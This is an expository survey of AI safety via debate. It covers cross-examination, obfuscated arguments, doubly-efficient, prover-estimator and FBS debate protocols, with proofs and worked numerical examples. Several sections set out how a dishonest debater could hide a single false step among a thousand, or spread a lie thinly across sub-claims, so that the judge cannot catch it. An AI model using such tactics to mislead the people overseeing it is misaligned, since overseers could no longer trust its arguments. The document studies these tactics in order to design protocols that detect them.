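To choose good questions, the honest debater needs to know how its opponent's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues assume it does, because the debaters are copies of the same model. A commenter on their work objected that each copy might spend its effort on its own position and know little about the other's. One possible remedy, suggested by Irving and colleagues, is to let each debater see the opponent's activations (the numbers inside a neural network as it works) from earlier turns. They expect this to make intentional lies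 trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

People can't be copied, so the team proposed two substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return to the round the question was about. The opponent then commits to an answer, and they replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back.

In the other, which the team hadn't tested, each debater has a partner who waits outside. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, her partner reads the debate up to the earlier statement and answers the same question as Alice. Bob's partner then sees both answers, and Bob's team wins the debate if he correctly guesses which came from Alice's partner. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time. Even if a wrong guess lost the debate, any team with less than a 50% chance of persuading the judge would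 do better to challenge.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, debaters can settle much harder problems if they can question copies of each other. The simplest example is a long computation whose memory is too large to describe. If Alice's copies consistently report the same memory contents at each point, Bob can treat their answers as if she had written out the whole computation. He finds a false step by repeatedly halving the part of the computation he is searching, and the judge needs to read only the few digits that step uses. If Alice changes one of those digits to make the step look correct, Bob asks copies of her from the start of the debate for that digit and shows that she has contradicted herself.

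The same approach works if Alice's evidence is too long for anyone to write down. Suppose a short rule describes a map with 10³⁰ regions, and Alice claims that three colours are enough to colour it so that no two neighbouring regions match. She can't list the colour of every region, but Bob can ask her copies about individual regions.

If Alice is right, all the copies can follow one valid colouring, and Bob finds nothing wrong. If she is wrong, any colouring they follow gives at least two neighbouring regions the same colour. Bob asks one copy about the first of these regions and another copy about the second, then shows the judge both answers. If the copies don't follow a single colouring, he can ask several about the same region until two disagree. In an open debate, Alice would remember her first answer and name a different colour for the neighbour.

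This question belongs to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers a computer can check in exponential time when given the right evidence, which may itself be exponentially long. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE and EXP. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, had already studied games in which a player forgets its earlier moves. Such a player is in much the same position as a series of copies that can't communicate. Feigenbaum later summarised what debates with polynomially many messages can decide:

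| What the debaters know | Questions they can settle |
|---|---|
| Both hear and remember everything | PSPACE |
| Each exchanges private messages with the judge and remembers its own | EXP |
| The debater arguing for "yes" forgets, the other doesn't | NEXP |
| The debater arguing for "no" forgets, the other doesn't | coNEXP |

The class coNEXP is NEXP with "yes" and "no" swapped. Bob can test only the forgetful debater's evidence in this way, so it matters which side forgets.

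*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* compares debate with other proposed training methods and warns that its proofs assume optimal play. The proofs also give only lower bounds, so a method might settle harder questions than its list of complexity classes indicates. The revised list in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* still places ordinary debate at PSPACE and debate with cross-examination at NEXP.

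Optimal play may not exist under the 2019 version of cross-examination. A dishonest debater does best if its copies agree with each other but its opponent, who is also a copy, can't predict their answers. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates lose if they choose different moves. If each player chooses at random, teammates match a third of the time. If a team is known to choose rock, the other team chooses paper. The researchers think their game has no equilibrium and worry that training could become unstable.

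The NEXP theorem avoids this difficulty because each player randomly chooses a complete plan at the start and keeps to it, so even a forgetful player gives consistent answers. Copies of an AI system would need to share a plan that their opponent couldn't see, which conflicts with letting debaters read each other's activations.

The theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the map example, Bob may have to search 10³⁰ regions to find two neighbours with the same colour. With ordinary computing power, he might know that Alice is wrong but be unable to find them. Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol designed to address this problem, does not let debaters answer each other with counterarguments. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem whether an improved version could bring back counterarguments and perhaps cross-examination.

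## When the honest debater cannot find the flaw

A debater can know an argument is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. Beth Barnes had this problem while playing both sides of one of OpenAI's physics debates, about whether one of two pipes squirts water further. She was confident that without friction they must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which says pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe has higher pressure and squirts further. Barnes and colleagues report that she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't point to the flaw.

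The honest debater might still have won with the perpetual motion argument. But the team wanted judges to decide one small claim instead of weighing two large arguments, because that seemed more likely to work on subjects the judge doesn't understand.

The proofs that debate can settle any question in PSPACE, or in NEXP with cross-examination, avoid this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Researchers didn't expect real debaters to have that, but they hoped a capable model could find the errors in an enormous argument by exploring small parts of it. Barnes and Christiano called this hope overly optimistic in *Debate update* (December 2020). The obstacle is what they call an obfuscated argument, which has so many steps that a random search is unlikely to find one of the few flawed ones. Alice doesn't know where the flaws are either, so knowing everything she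 knows doesn't help Bob find them.

### One false step in a thousand

Suppose Alice claims that a number with more than 600 digits is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. Both debaters learn from a quick test that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, each equally likely to contain a factor, and claims for each range that it contains none. If all 1,000 claims were true, the number would be prime, but one of them is false.

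Bob knows that one claim is false, but he can only guess which. If he can challenge one claim, he picks the false one once in 1,000 debates. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, Alice averages 0.998 for an answer that both debaters know is wrong.

Recursion lowers Bob's chances further. Each range is still far too large for the judge to check, so Alice divides the one Bob challenged into 1,000 smaller ranges. If his first guess was wrong, all her new claims are true and he can't win. If it was right, he has to guess again, so his chance of being right both times is one in a million. Reaching a single number takes about 100 rounds, and his chance of guessing correctly every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Extra rounds let debaters with unlimited computing power cover a longer argument in a short debate, but they hurt Bob because he has to guess in each one.

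Bob does better if there are more errors, but each random choice between two halves discards half of them on average. With 32 errors among 1,024 steps, about one is left after five halvings, and five more halvings remain, so he ends at a false step in only one debate out of 32 on average.

The debate about counting primes can fail in the same way. Bob could win it because he could count the primes in each half of the range. Suppose instead that the debaters know the exact total but can only estimate the number in each part, unless the part is very small. Alice adds 8 to the total and spreads the excess evenly. Her subtotals are then too high by 4 on average, then by 2, then by 1, and neither debater can tell which ones are wrong. After ten halvings, the average excess is less than 0.01, so by the time the debaters reach a part they can count, her number for it is probably correct.

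Alice doesn't need a hard mathematical problem to do this. To defend any false claim F, she can pick a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false, then make two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, F is true.

In formal logic, the second claim counts as true whenever A is false. So if A is false, only the first claim is wrong, and if A is true, only the second is. If she chooses the statements carefully, she can split both claims again in the same way. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

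In an ordinary debate, she would choose relevant-sounding sub-claims that would probably be true if her answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. After enough rounds, either she is defending something true or Bob has let enough false claims pass for her to build a case on them.

### Hidden errors in physics arguments

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree in which every claim rests on the claims below it. At the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except to check every claim.

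Honest arguments looked similar. The researchers wrote out less than half of two honest trees, and each already had around 30 claims. The debaters' answers at the ends of the branches differed by at most a few percentage points, such as 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, a requirement the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

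This evidence is mostly qualitative. The researchers constructed the arguments themselves and didn't report how often the arguments misled judges. When a commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. Still, the arguments didn't depend on the team's rules, because similar tactics appeared in free-form debates.

### What to do with an unrefuted argument

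The judge needs a rule for large arguments in which nobody has found a flaw. OpenAI's 2019 rules treated such arguments as correct. The table compares this with two alternatives, assuming that Bob can challenge one step out of 1,000:

| Judge's rule | Alice's chance of winning with an honest argument | Her chance with one hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the argument | 100% | 99.9% |
| Reject the argument | 0% | 0% |
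| Toss a coin | 50% | 49.95% |

If the judge accepts unrefuted arguments, obfuscation almost always wins. If the judge rejects them, Bob can defeat a correct argument just by saying there must be a flaw somewhere, so agents have no reason to give answers that need long arguments. Tossing a coin doesn't help either, because the judge sees almost the same thing whether the argument is correct or flawed. Under all three rules, honesty gains Alice at most 0.1 percentage points, so she would do better with a wrong answer that is slightly more appealing for some other reason.

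*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. Suppose each debater can support either answer with an argument that the other can't refute, and the judge calls this a draw. Both debaters then score 0 whichever answers they give, so neither can gain by switching. Every pair of answers is therefore an equilibrium, including the one in which both debaters give the wrong answer.

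The judge could check steps at random instead. To have a 95% chance of finding a single flaw among 1,000 steps, the judge would have to check 950. But if the conclusion could be wrong only when at least 100 steps were flawed, 29 checks would be enough. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be able to verify only arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe many important decisions have no such argument.

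### The first proposed remedies

Even if Bob can't find the false step, he can state how likely each step is to be false. If the steps were independent, a 1,000-step argument would be about 90% likely to be correct with each step 99.99% likely to be correct, but only about 37% likely with each step at 99.9%. The judge would therefore have to tell whether steps are 99.99% or 99.9% likely to be correct.

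Barnes and Christiano's rules already included a scoring rule for stated probabilities, because a debater who only wants to win will exaggerate. Suppose Alice says a step is 99.99% likely to be true, Bob says 99.9%, and Bob is right. If a debater's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability their opponent gave it, Alice gains 0.0013 when the step is true and loses 3.3 when it is false. She loses about 0.002 on average, so honesty is the better strategy, but training could easily miss such a small difference.

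A commenter suggested holding a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. This might work for the 600-digit number, because Bob can explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. Alice's failure to find a flaw in his proof would then count for more than his failure to find one in hers. But a physicist may distrust an argument only because similar approaches have turned out messy before, and a judge without that experience has little reason to believe the physicist. Barnes and Christiano thought another method might be needed for knowledge a model has gained from patterns in data.

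Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge understands, and then quote from them. This works if the arguments are short enough to write, but it limits debate to questions in the complexity class MA. For these questions, a judge with ordinary computing power and a source of randomness can check a "yes" answer from a written argument of manageable length.

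### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023, published at ICML 2024), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras accept this limit and prove what debate can achieve within it. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power and the judge needs far less.

The debate is about whether a set of instructions produces the answer "yes" on a given input. The instructions may call for human judgment, for example on whether a medical study has an obvious flaw. An oracle query is one small question put to human judgment. The debaters answer these queries by predicting what people would say. Only the judge asks actual people, so only the judge's queries take up people's time.

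Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". For each input x, the judge's procedure V defines a game with these payoffs:

Alice's payoff = probability that V accepts her claim

Bob's payoff = 1 − that probability

The payoffs add up to 1, but subtracting one half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's best strategy. A protocol is therefore a family of zero-sum games, one for each input. It has to meet two conditions:

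- If the right answer is "yes", honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- If the right answer is "no", Alice wins with probability at most s against honest Bob, whatever she does.

Here, c is above one half and s is below it. The honest debater has limited computing power, but the conditions must hold even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The conditions formalize the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also ensure that the debater with the right answer wins more than half the time in every equilibrium, because that debater can always use the honest strategy.

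### When everyone would answer alike

In the simpler version, human judgment gives one fixed answer to each question. As in the circuit debates described earlier, Alice writes down the result of every step, now including her predictions of human answers. Bob then names a step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, consulting a person when the step requires human judgment, and Alice wins if it is correct.

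The circuit results assumed unlimited debaters. Here, Bob needs only enough computing power to carry out the computation himself and compare the results.

This also prevents the trick with the 600-digit number. Alice can no longer claim that a whole range contains no factor, because she would have to write down a check for every number in it, and there are far too many.

The paper also gives a version with short statements, which uses the same repeated halving as the PSPACE proof. The judge has to read the whole memory in each round, so this version works best when the memory is small.

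### When people disagree

People often disagree, so the second version treats each human answer as random. In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn and asks Alice to combine existing studies, excluding any with a clear methodological flaw. If three quarters of people would see such a flaw in a study, the honest prediction is a probability of 75% rather than "yes" or "no".

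Holland and colleagues later studied this protocol for hidden messages. Alice states the probability that each result is "yes", and Bob can challenge the latest one. If he never does, the final result decides who wins.

To draw each result, the debaters need a random number that neither controls, so that Alice can't choose the results that suit her. Each asks a new copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the sum is above 1. The result is "yes" if the final number is no higher than Alice's probability. Neither copy sees the other's number, so the final number is random as long as one debater is honest.

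If Bob challenges, the judge asks people the question many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with Alice's probability. Alice wins if the two numbers are close enough.

Small errors in the probabilities can add up over a long computation, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number K to measure how sensitive the computation is to them. If every probability of a human answering "yes" changes by at most δ, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than K times δ. K is about 1 for a computation that asks only one question. It is much larger for a computation that ends in "yes" only if 1,000 studies all pass inspection. Lowering each study's chance of passing from 99.99% to 99.9% lowers the chance of a final "yes" from about 90% to 37%, so K is at least about 600.

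The required precision is based on d, which is 150 times K. With K equal to 1, the tolerances are:

| | Tolerance | Size when K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in honest Alice's estimate | Less than 1/(8d) | 1/1,200 |
| Gap at which the judge rejects her probability | 1/(4d) | 1/600 |
| Gap at which honest Bob makes a challenge | 1/(2d) | 1/300 |

Honest Alice usually survives a challenge because her error and the judge's sampling error together stay below 1/600. Bob waits for a larger gap before challenging, so he is fairly sure of winning. The errors he lets pass are very likely too small to change the probability of a final "yes" by more than 1/150.

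### Running times and human answers

The table gives the main theorems for a computation of T steps. S is the amount of memory it uses, and l is the length of one oracle query. All entries leave out constant factors.

| Version | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Oracle queries | Right side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, repeated halving | T log T | S log T | Constant | Always |
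| Fixed answers, full written computation | T log T | l log T | Constant | Always |
| Random answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² | At least 60% of the time |

In the two versions with fixed answers, the judge needs at most one oracle query, however long the computation is. In the random version, the majority result of several debates is more reliable than the result of one, and with 101 debates it would be right about 98% of the time.

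The theorem for random answers assumes that the computation outputs the right answer more than two thirds of the time. An honest debater can lose if the computation goes wrong, small errors add up or the judge's sample is unrepresentative. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that even with these risks combined, the honest debater has at least a 60% chance of winning. They also checked a slightly different version of the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

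The number of oracle queries doesn't depend on T, but the omitted constant is very large. When Bob makes a challenge, the judge takes 192 × d² × ln(100) samples, which is about 20 million even if K is 1. In the example with 1,000 studies, the judge would take more than seven trillion. A tighter proof might lower these numbers, but the judge would still have to distinguish probabilities that differ by a fraction of a percentage point. Even apart from the constant, the protocol saves human answers only if K is well below the square root of T.

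The same results hold if Alice has to find a solution herself. She first writes a proposed plan and an argument for it, and the debate is then about whether this argument passes a step-by-step check. The running times apply when an honest Alice already has the plan and the argument, so they don't include the time it takes to find them.

### Doing without the second debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They ask whether a single model could convince the judge instead, and cite a proof that this is impossible for some computations that rely on human answers. If the result depends on 1,000 human answers all being right, the judge has to check every one, because there is no second model to point out a false one.

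A single model can be enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result doesn't change when a small share of the answers is wrong. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the number of oracle queries grows in inverse proportion to that share, so tolerating 1% wrong answers takes about five times as many queries as tolerating 5%. This protocol assumes that a cheating model has limited computing power. Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement when the answers come from fallible people, and suggest asking several people and taking the majority view.

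### Arguments too long to write out

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments because the honest debater can carry out the entire computation. It therefore doesn't cover problems that debaters can divide into parts but can't work through completely. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a debater defending a large piece of software it wrote would, under doubly-efficient debate, have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

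The debaters may know the answer without being able to write this much. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that uses shortcuts to solve a problem in a few steps that people can't judge. Suppose it takes 1,000 such steps, and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000. The full argument then has a million steps. Alice could instead write only her 1,000 steps, let Bob choose one, and then explain that one, for a total of 2,000 steps.

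But this brings back recursion, and with it obfuscation. Alice can include one false claim among others that neither debater knows how to check. Bob again has to guess which step to ask her to explain, or both debaters have to work through all million steps.

One possible remedy is for Bob to test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument relies on. For the 600-digit number, he can multiply two large primes himself and ask a new copy of Alice which ranges contain a factor of the product. If she claims that none does, he reveals the primes and wins. Bob needs a problem whose answer he secretly knows but which looks to Alice like the ones in the debate. He can't always create one, because for some cryptographic puzzles, building a puzzle around a chosen solution is as hard as solving the original.

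Alice could also reply that she doesn't know. This would count against her only if Bob could show that his question was about as hard as the ones she claimed to have answered. In the comments on the proposal, its developers said they didn't know a useful way to express that similarity mathematically.

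## Rules that make fragile arguments lose

Alice beats Bob with an obfuscated argument because the rules require him to name its false step. Two newer protocols remove this requirement. In prover-estimator debate, he only has to say how likely each step is to be true. In FBS debate, he picks steps at random, and Alice loses if her argument is so fragile that random picks would rarely find an error.

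### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate in 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. She splits the claim into sub-claims. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, determines whether the claim is true given which sub-claims are true.
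4. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with this as the new claim.
6. After d splits, Alice says in which direction Bob's probability for the last claim is wrong, and a person judges that claim.

After each split, Alice earns on average

stake × direction × (probability that Bob's latest numbers imply for the claim − his earlier probability for it)

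The direction is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise. For the last claim, the human verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) replaces the implied probability. Alice also earns a small amount at the start, proportional to the probability Bob assigned to her answer. Bob receives the negative of what Alice earns.

Suppose Bob gives a 40% probability to the claim that a drug works. Alice says this is too low and splits the claim into 12 studies, at least seven of which must support the drug. If Bob's probabilities for the studies imply a 70% chance that at least seven do, Alice earns 0.3 times the stake. If she had said "too high", she would have lost the same amount.

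Alice now has to find the error. Suppose she again says that the 600-digit number is prime because none of 1,000 ranges contains a factor. Bob gives her answer a probability of 0% and says that exactly one of her 1,000 claims is false. He considers each equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 99.9% probability of being true. His numbers are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from splitting her answer into these claims. She can pick a range and say that 99.9% is too low. If a person could judge that range directly, she would gain 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and lose 0.999 in the other, for an average of zero.

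### Why the argument has to be stable

The protocol must also stop Bob from lying about a true claim. His best method is to spread the lie over the sub-claims so thinly that his probability for each one is almost right. Stability limits how thinly he can spread it. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold even if the errors tend to occur together.

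Suppose eight of the 12 studies support the drug. To deny that at least seven do, Bob has to deny that two of the eight do. If he chooses the two at random, he denies each of the eight with probability 1/4. He can't make all eight probabilities lower than 1/4, so ρ is 4.

The stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each step, to make up for the shrinking errors. With ρ = 4 and two splits, the stakes are 1/64 for the opening answers, 1/16 after the first split, 1/4 after the second and 1 for the human verdict. Suppose Alice correctly answers "yes" and Bob gives this a probability of 0%, which saves him the 1/64 he would otherwise have paid her. He can stop lying at any of three points:

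| When Bob's numbers become correct | His earlier error for the claim in question | Stake | Bob loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first split | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| After the second split | At least 1/4 | 1/4 | At least 1/16 |
| Never, so the human verdict exposes him | At least 1/16 | 1 | At least 1/16 |

Alice always picks the sub-claim where Bob's number is furthest from the truth. Whatever Bob does, he loses at least four times as much by lying as he saves.

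A correct argument can fail to win if it is fragile. Suppose Alice presents a correct proof with 1,000 steps, all of which must be right. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong without knowing which, so he gives each step a 0.999 probability of being right. That is off by only 0.001, which is all Alice can gain from the human verdict on a step. Bob can make the same claim about a flawed proof, so Alice has almost nothing to gain from either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation. In their protocol, an honest argument must be stable to win, but a dishonest one loses whether or not it is stable.

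The 2025 version defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the ones before it, which made the main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and fixed it by using the separate probability of each sub-claim, as above.

### An average over questions

The corrected theorem has two halves. If Alice can answer every sub-claim and her splits are stable, an honest strategy earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. And for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob limits her average payoff to

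(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where Bob can make η smaller by doing more computation. Wrong answers therefore lower the most she can earn.

The proof constructs this Bob in steps, starting with one who considers every combination of true and false sub-claims equally likely. Each step uses a test, built from Alice's strategy, that can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth on average, and adjusts the probabilities to reduce the difference. After a limited number of steps, no such test remains, and Alice has no reliable way to exploit Bob's errors.

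The guarantee is average-case because these tests average over many questions. Bob may be badly wrong about a particular question, as long as Alice can't exploit such errors overall. The judge therefore can't tell from a single debate's payoff whether Alice's answer was right.

The guarantee is a Stackelberg one because the proof fixes Alice and then adjusts Bob to her. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he can catch up. Nobody could train Bob by the method in the proof, because it compares his probabilities with the right answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists and how large he needs to be.

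Bob may need to be very large. The bound on his size grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per split, and for 12 studies this factor is about 69 billion. The bound also grows with 1/η², which is about 170 billion if ρ is 4, d is 5 and Alice must be right more than 95% of the time in equilibrium. A better proof might lower these figures. The equilibrium result also assumes that, for nearly every question, Alice can present a stable argument and answer its sub-claims. With the same numbers, each of these two conditions can fail on at most about one question in 400,000.

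Bob also needs to know roughly what Alice knows. A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post announcing the protocol, asked what would happen if only Alice knew where the flaw was. Irving replied that the protocol assumes the debaters have similar knowledge and computing power. If Alice were a stronger model, she could steer the debate in ways that Bob couldn't defend against.

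Another commenter asked about people who tend to believe positively worded claims and doubt negatively worded ones. Alice writes the sub-claims and picks which one to pursue, so she can choose wordings that make human judgments inconsistent. Bob then has to contradict either the judge or his own earlier numbers. Irving agreed that such systematic errors are a serious problem.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

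Chen, Li, Xun and Brown-Cohen went on to propose a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which handles the same class of stable arguments. They call it FBS debate, after fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the study of how many questions one needs to ask to evaluate a function. Bob no longer estimates whether anything is true:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Under the agreed rule, these answers must imply her answer to the claim.
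3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the result is above a limit ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and Alice splits it in turn.
5. After d splits, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if she answered it correctly.

A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims for which reversing all of Alice's answers would reverse her conclusion. Fractional block sensitivity measures, roughly, how many separate ways there are for the conclusion to be wrong. If the smallest sensitive blocks don't overlap, it is the number of such blocks. If they do, they have to share the sub-claims they have in common. Formally, each sensitive block B receives a weight w(B), and the sensitivity is the solution of a linear program:

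maximise the sum of all w(B)

subject to w(B) ≥ 0 and, for each sub-claim, total weight of the blocks containing it ≤ 1

A second linear program has the same solution but gives a weight t(i) to each sub-claim i:

minimise the sum of all t(i)

subject to t(i) ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block, total weight of the sub-claims in it ≥ 1

Bob picks sub-claim i with probability equal to its weight t(i) divided by the sum of all the weights. A split is ρ-stable exactly when its sensitivity at the right answers is at most ρ, so both protocols require the same thing of an honest argument.

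Suppose Alice supports a claim with 99 published papers. Each sub-claim is that a particular paper is correct and supports the claim.

| Alice's answers | Agreed rule | Smallest sensitive blocks | Weight of each supporting paper | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 papers support it | Majority | Any 17 of the 66 | 1/17 | 66/17, or about 3.9 |
| 50 papers support it | Majority | Any one of the 50 | 1 | 50 |
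| All 99 support it | All must support it | Any one of the 99 | 1 | 99 |

A majority means at least 50 papers, so 17 of the 66 have to be wrong before the first conclusion fails. For large numbers of papers, the sensitivity of a two-thirds majority approaches 4, the figure the paper gives. If the rule requires all n sub-claims to be true, the sensitivity is n.

This creates a dilemma for a dishonest Alice. Suppose only 49 papers support the claim and the limit is 4. She could lie about one paper and say that 50 do, but Bob would then reject her argument as too sensitive. She could say that 66 do, but then at least 17 are lies, and Bob has about a 26% chance of picking one.

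Bob doesn't need to know anything about the papers to do his calculation. It can still be difficult, because the linear program has a condition for every sensitive block, and 99 papers have far too many blocks to list. A short formula is enough here because every paper counts equally, but a more irregular rule might be hard to analyse.

### The chance of catching a lie

If Alice's first answer is wrong and every split passes Bob's check, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The proof follows her error down through the argument:

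1. Suppose her answer to the current claim is wrong. Some of her answers to the sub-claims must be wrong too, because correct ones would have implied the right conclusion.
2. Correcting all the wrong ones would reverse her conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block.
3. The weights in any sensitive block add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.
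4. If he does, Alice's answer to the new claim is also wrong, and the same reasoning applies to the next split.
5. After d splits, the probability that her last answer is wrong is at least 1/ρ^d, and a person then sees that it is.

If she breaks a rule along the way or fails Bob's check, she loses immediately, which only raises the probability.

With ρ = 4 and d = 5, a single debate catches a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. If Alice has to win every one of N independent debates, a wrong answer survives them all with probability at most (1 − 1/1,024)^N. This falls to 1% after about 4,700 debates. Splitting every claim into 99 sub-claims five times would produce 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, questions for people to judge:

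| Sensitivity of each split | Chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | At least 1 in 1,024 | About 4,700 |
| 50 | At least 1 in 312.5 million | About 1.4 billion |
| 99 | At least 1 in 9.5 billion | About 44 billion |

The saving in human judgments is enormous in the first row, but in the last row, checking every question once would take fewer. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment in any of these cases, but the debaters would have to work through all 9.5 billion questions themselves.

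Each of the 4,700 debates ends with a human judgment, and a single loss is enough to reject Alice's answer. This rule works only if people don't make random mistakes. If they misjudge one question in 1,000, an honest Alice has about a 99% chance of losing at least one debate. The designer would then have to compare her loss rate with the human error rate, which takes more debates.

### Whether honesty is dominant

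*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. For Alice, this is true even in a single debate. If she answers correctly and has a stable argument, she is certain to win, so no other strategy can do better.

But lying lowers her expected score in a single debate only slightly. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, she may win up to 1,023 times out of 1,024 with a wrong answer. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, she averages up to 0.998 when she lies and 1 when she is honest. Under the old rules, she also averaged 0.998 by hiding one false step among 1,000, but now she can't average more than that, even though the full argument has billions of parts. She still does better to lie if a wrong answer saves her effort or serves another aim worth more than 0.002.

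Random sampling guarantees Bob a minimum chance of winning against any Alice, but it isn't strictly dominant in a single debate because another strategy may do better against a particular Alice. If she always lies about only the first sub-claim, a Bob who always picks that one wins every time, while random sampling may hardly ever win. If Alice must get through 4,700 debates without being caught, random sampling catches her with at least 99% probability, so no other strategy could improve Bob's chance of winning by more than one percentage point. Honesty is therefore close to dominant for Bob in the repeated protocol, and the paper's claim that he wins with overwhelming probability also assumes repetition.

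The two protocols compare as follows:

| | Prover-estimator debate | FBS debate |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Estimate probabilities for the sub-claims | Check sensitivity and sample |
| What Bob must know about the subject | About as much as Alice | Nothing |
| Who picks the next sub-claim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| What the guarantee covers | An average over questions | Each question separately |
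| Bob's good strategy | Depends on Alice's | Is the same for every Alice |
| What honesty secures for Alice | An average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) | A certain win |

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues said they believed an average-case analysis was necessary, though they hadn't proved it. FBS debate shows that it isn't, at least for problems with stable arguments. It does this with a much simpler Bob. A computer program could play Bob whenever the sensitivity is easy to calculate, so there would be no second AI to train, and debate would amount to a random audit of Alice's argument.

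That makes FBS debate similar to the protocols of Chen and colleagues, who use a single model when a computation can tolerate a small share of wrong answers. Their condition is a special case of low sensitivity in which every answer has the same weight. If up to 5% of the answers can be wrong without changing the result, the sensitivity is at most 20. But they fix the whole computation at the start, while Alice can build her argument as the debate proceeds.

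Even a dominant strategy is useful only if training finds it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* studies debaters who don't know how the judge decides and have to learn it from a series of verdicts, without seeing the right answers. In some of its examples, opposed debaters can't learn to answer correctly, but cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes, by choosing the arguments and objections that will teach them the most about the judge. Cooperation assumes that both debaters want the right answer, an assumption the zero-sum game was meant to avoid.

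Wrong verdicts also do more harm in debate than false labels do in ordinary learning from labelled examples, where each false label typically adds about one mistake in the long run. For any fixed number N of ten or more, there are debate problems where the best learner makes at most N mistakes if all verdicts are right, but where every wrong verdict can add a number of mistakes proportional to N. Even a low rate of judging errors can therefore lead to a high rate of wrong answers.

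### A limit for every protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can check such an argument with far fewer questions unless it uses more information about human judgment. This holds even if Bob and the judge work together, see Alice's complete argument from the start and can talk to her as much as they like. But they can learn human judgments only by asking for them one at a time.

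Suppose a conclusion depends on all of 99 people's judgments, but the checker asks for only ten of them. At least one of the 99 people has at most a 10/99 chance of being asked. If that person would have said "no" instead of "yes", the right conclusion would be the opposite, but the checker would notice this at most about 10% of the time.

The same happens in longer arguments. If each of d splits has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the argument as a whole has a sensitivity of at least ρ^d. For any checker that asks m questions, there is then a set of judgments that would reverse the conclusion and that the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of touching. To be right with probability 1 − ε in both cases, it needs at least

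(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

questions. For ρ = 4, d = 5 and 99% reliability, this is about 1,000. FBS debate uses about 4,700, so a better protocol could save at most four fifths of the questions.

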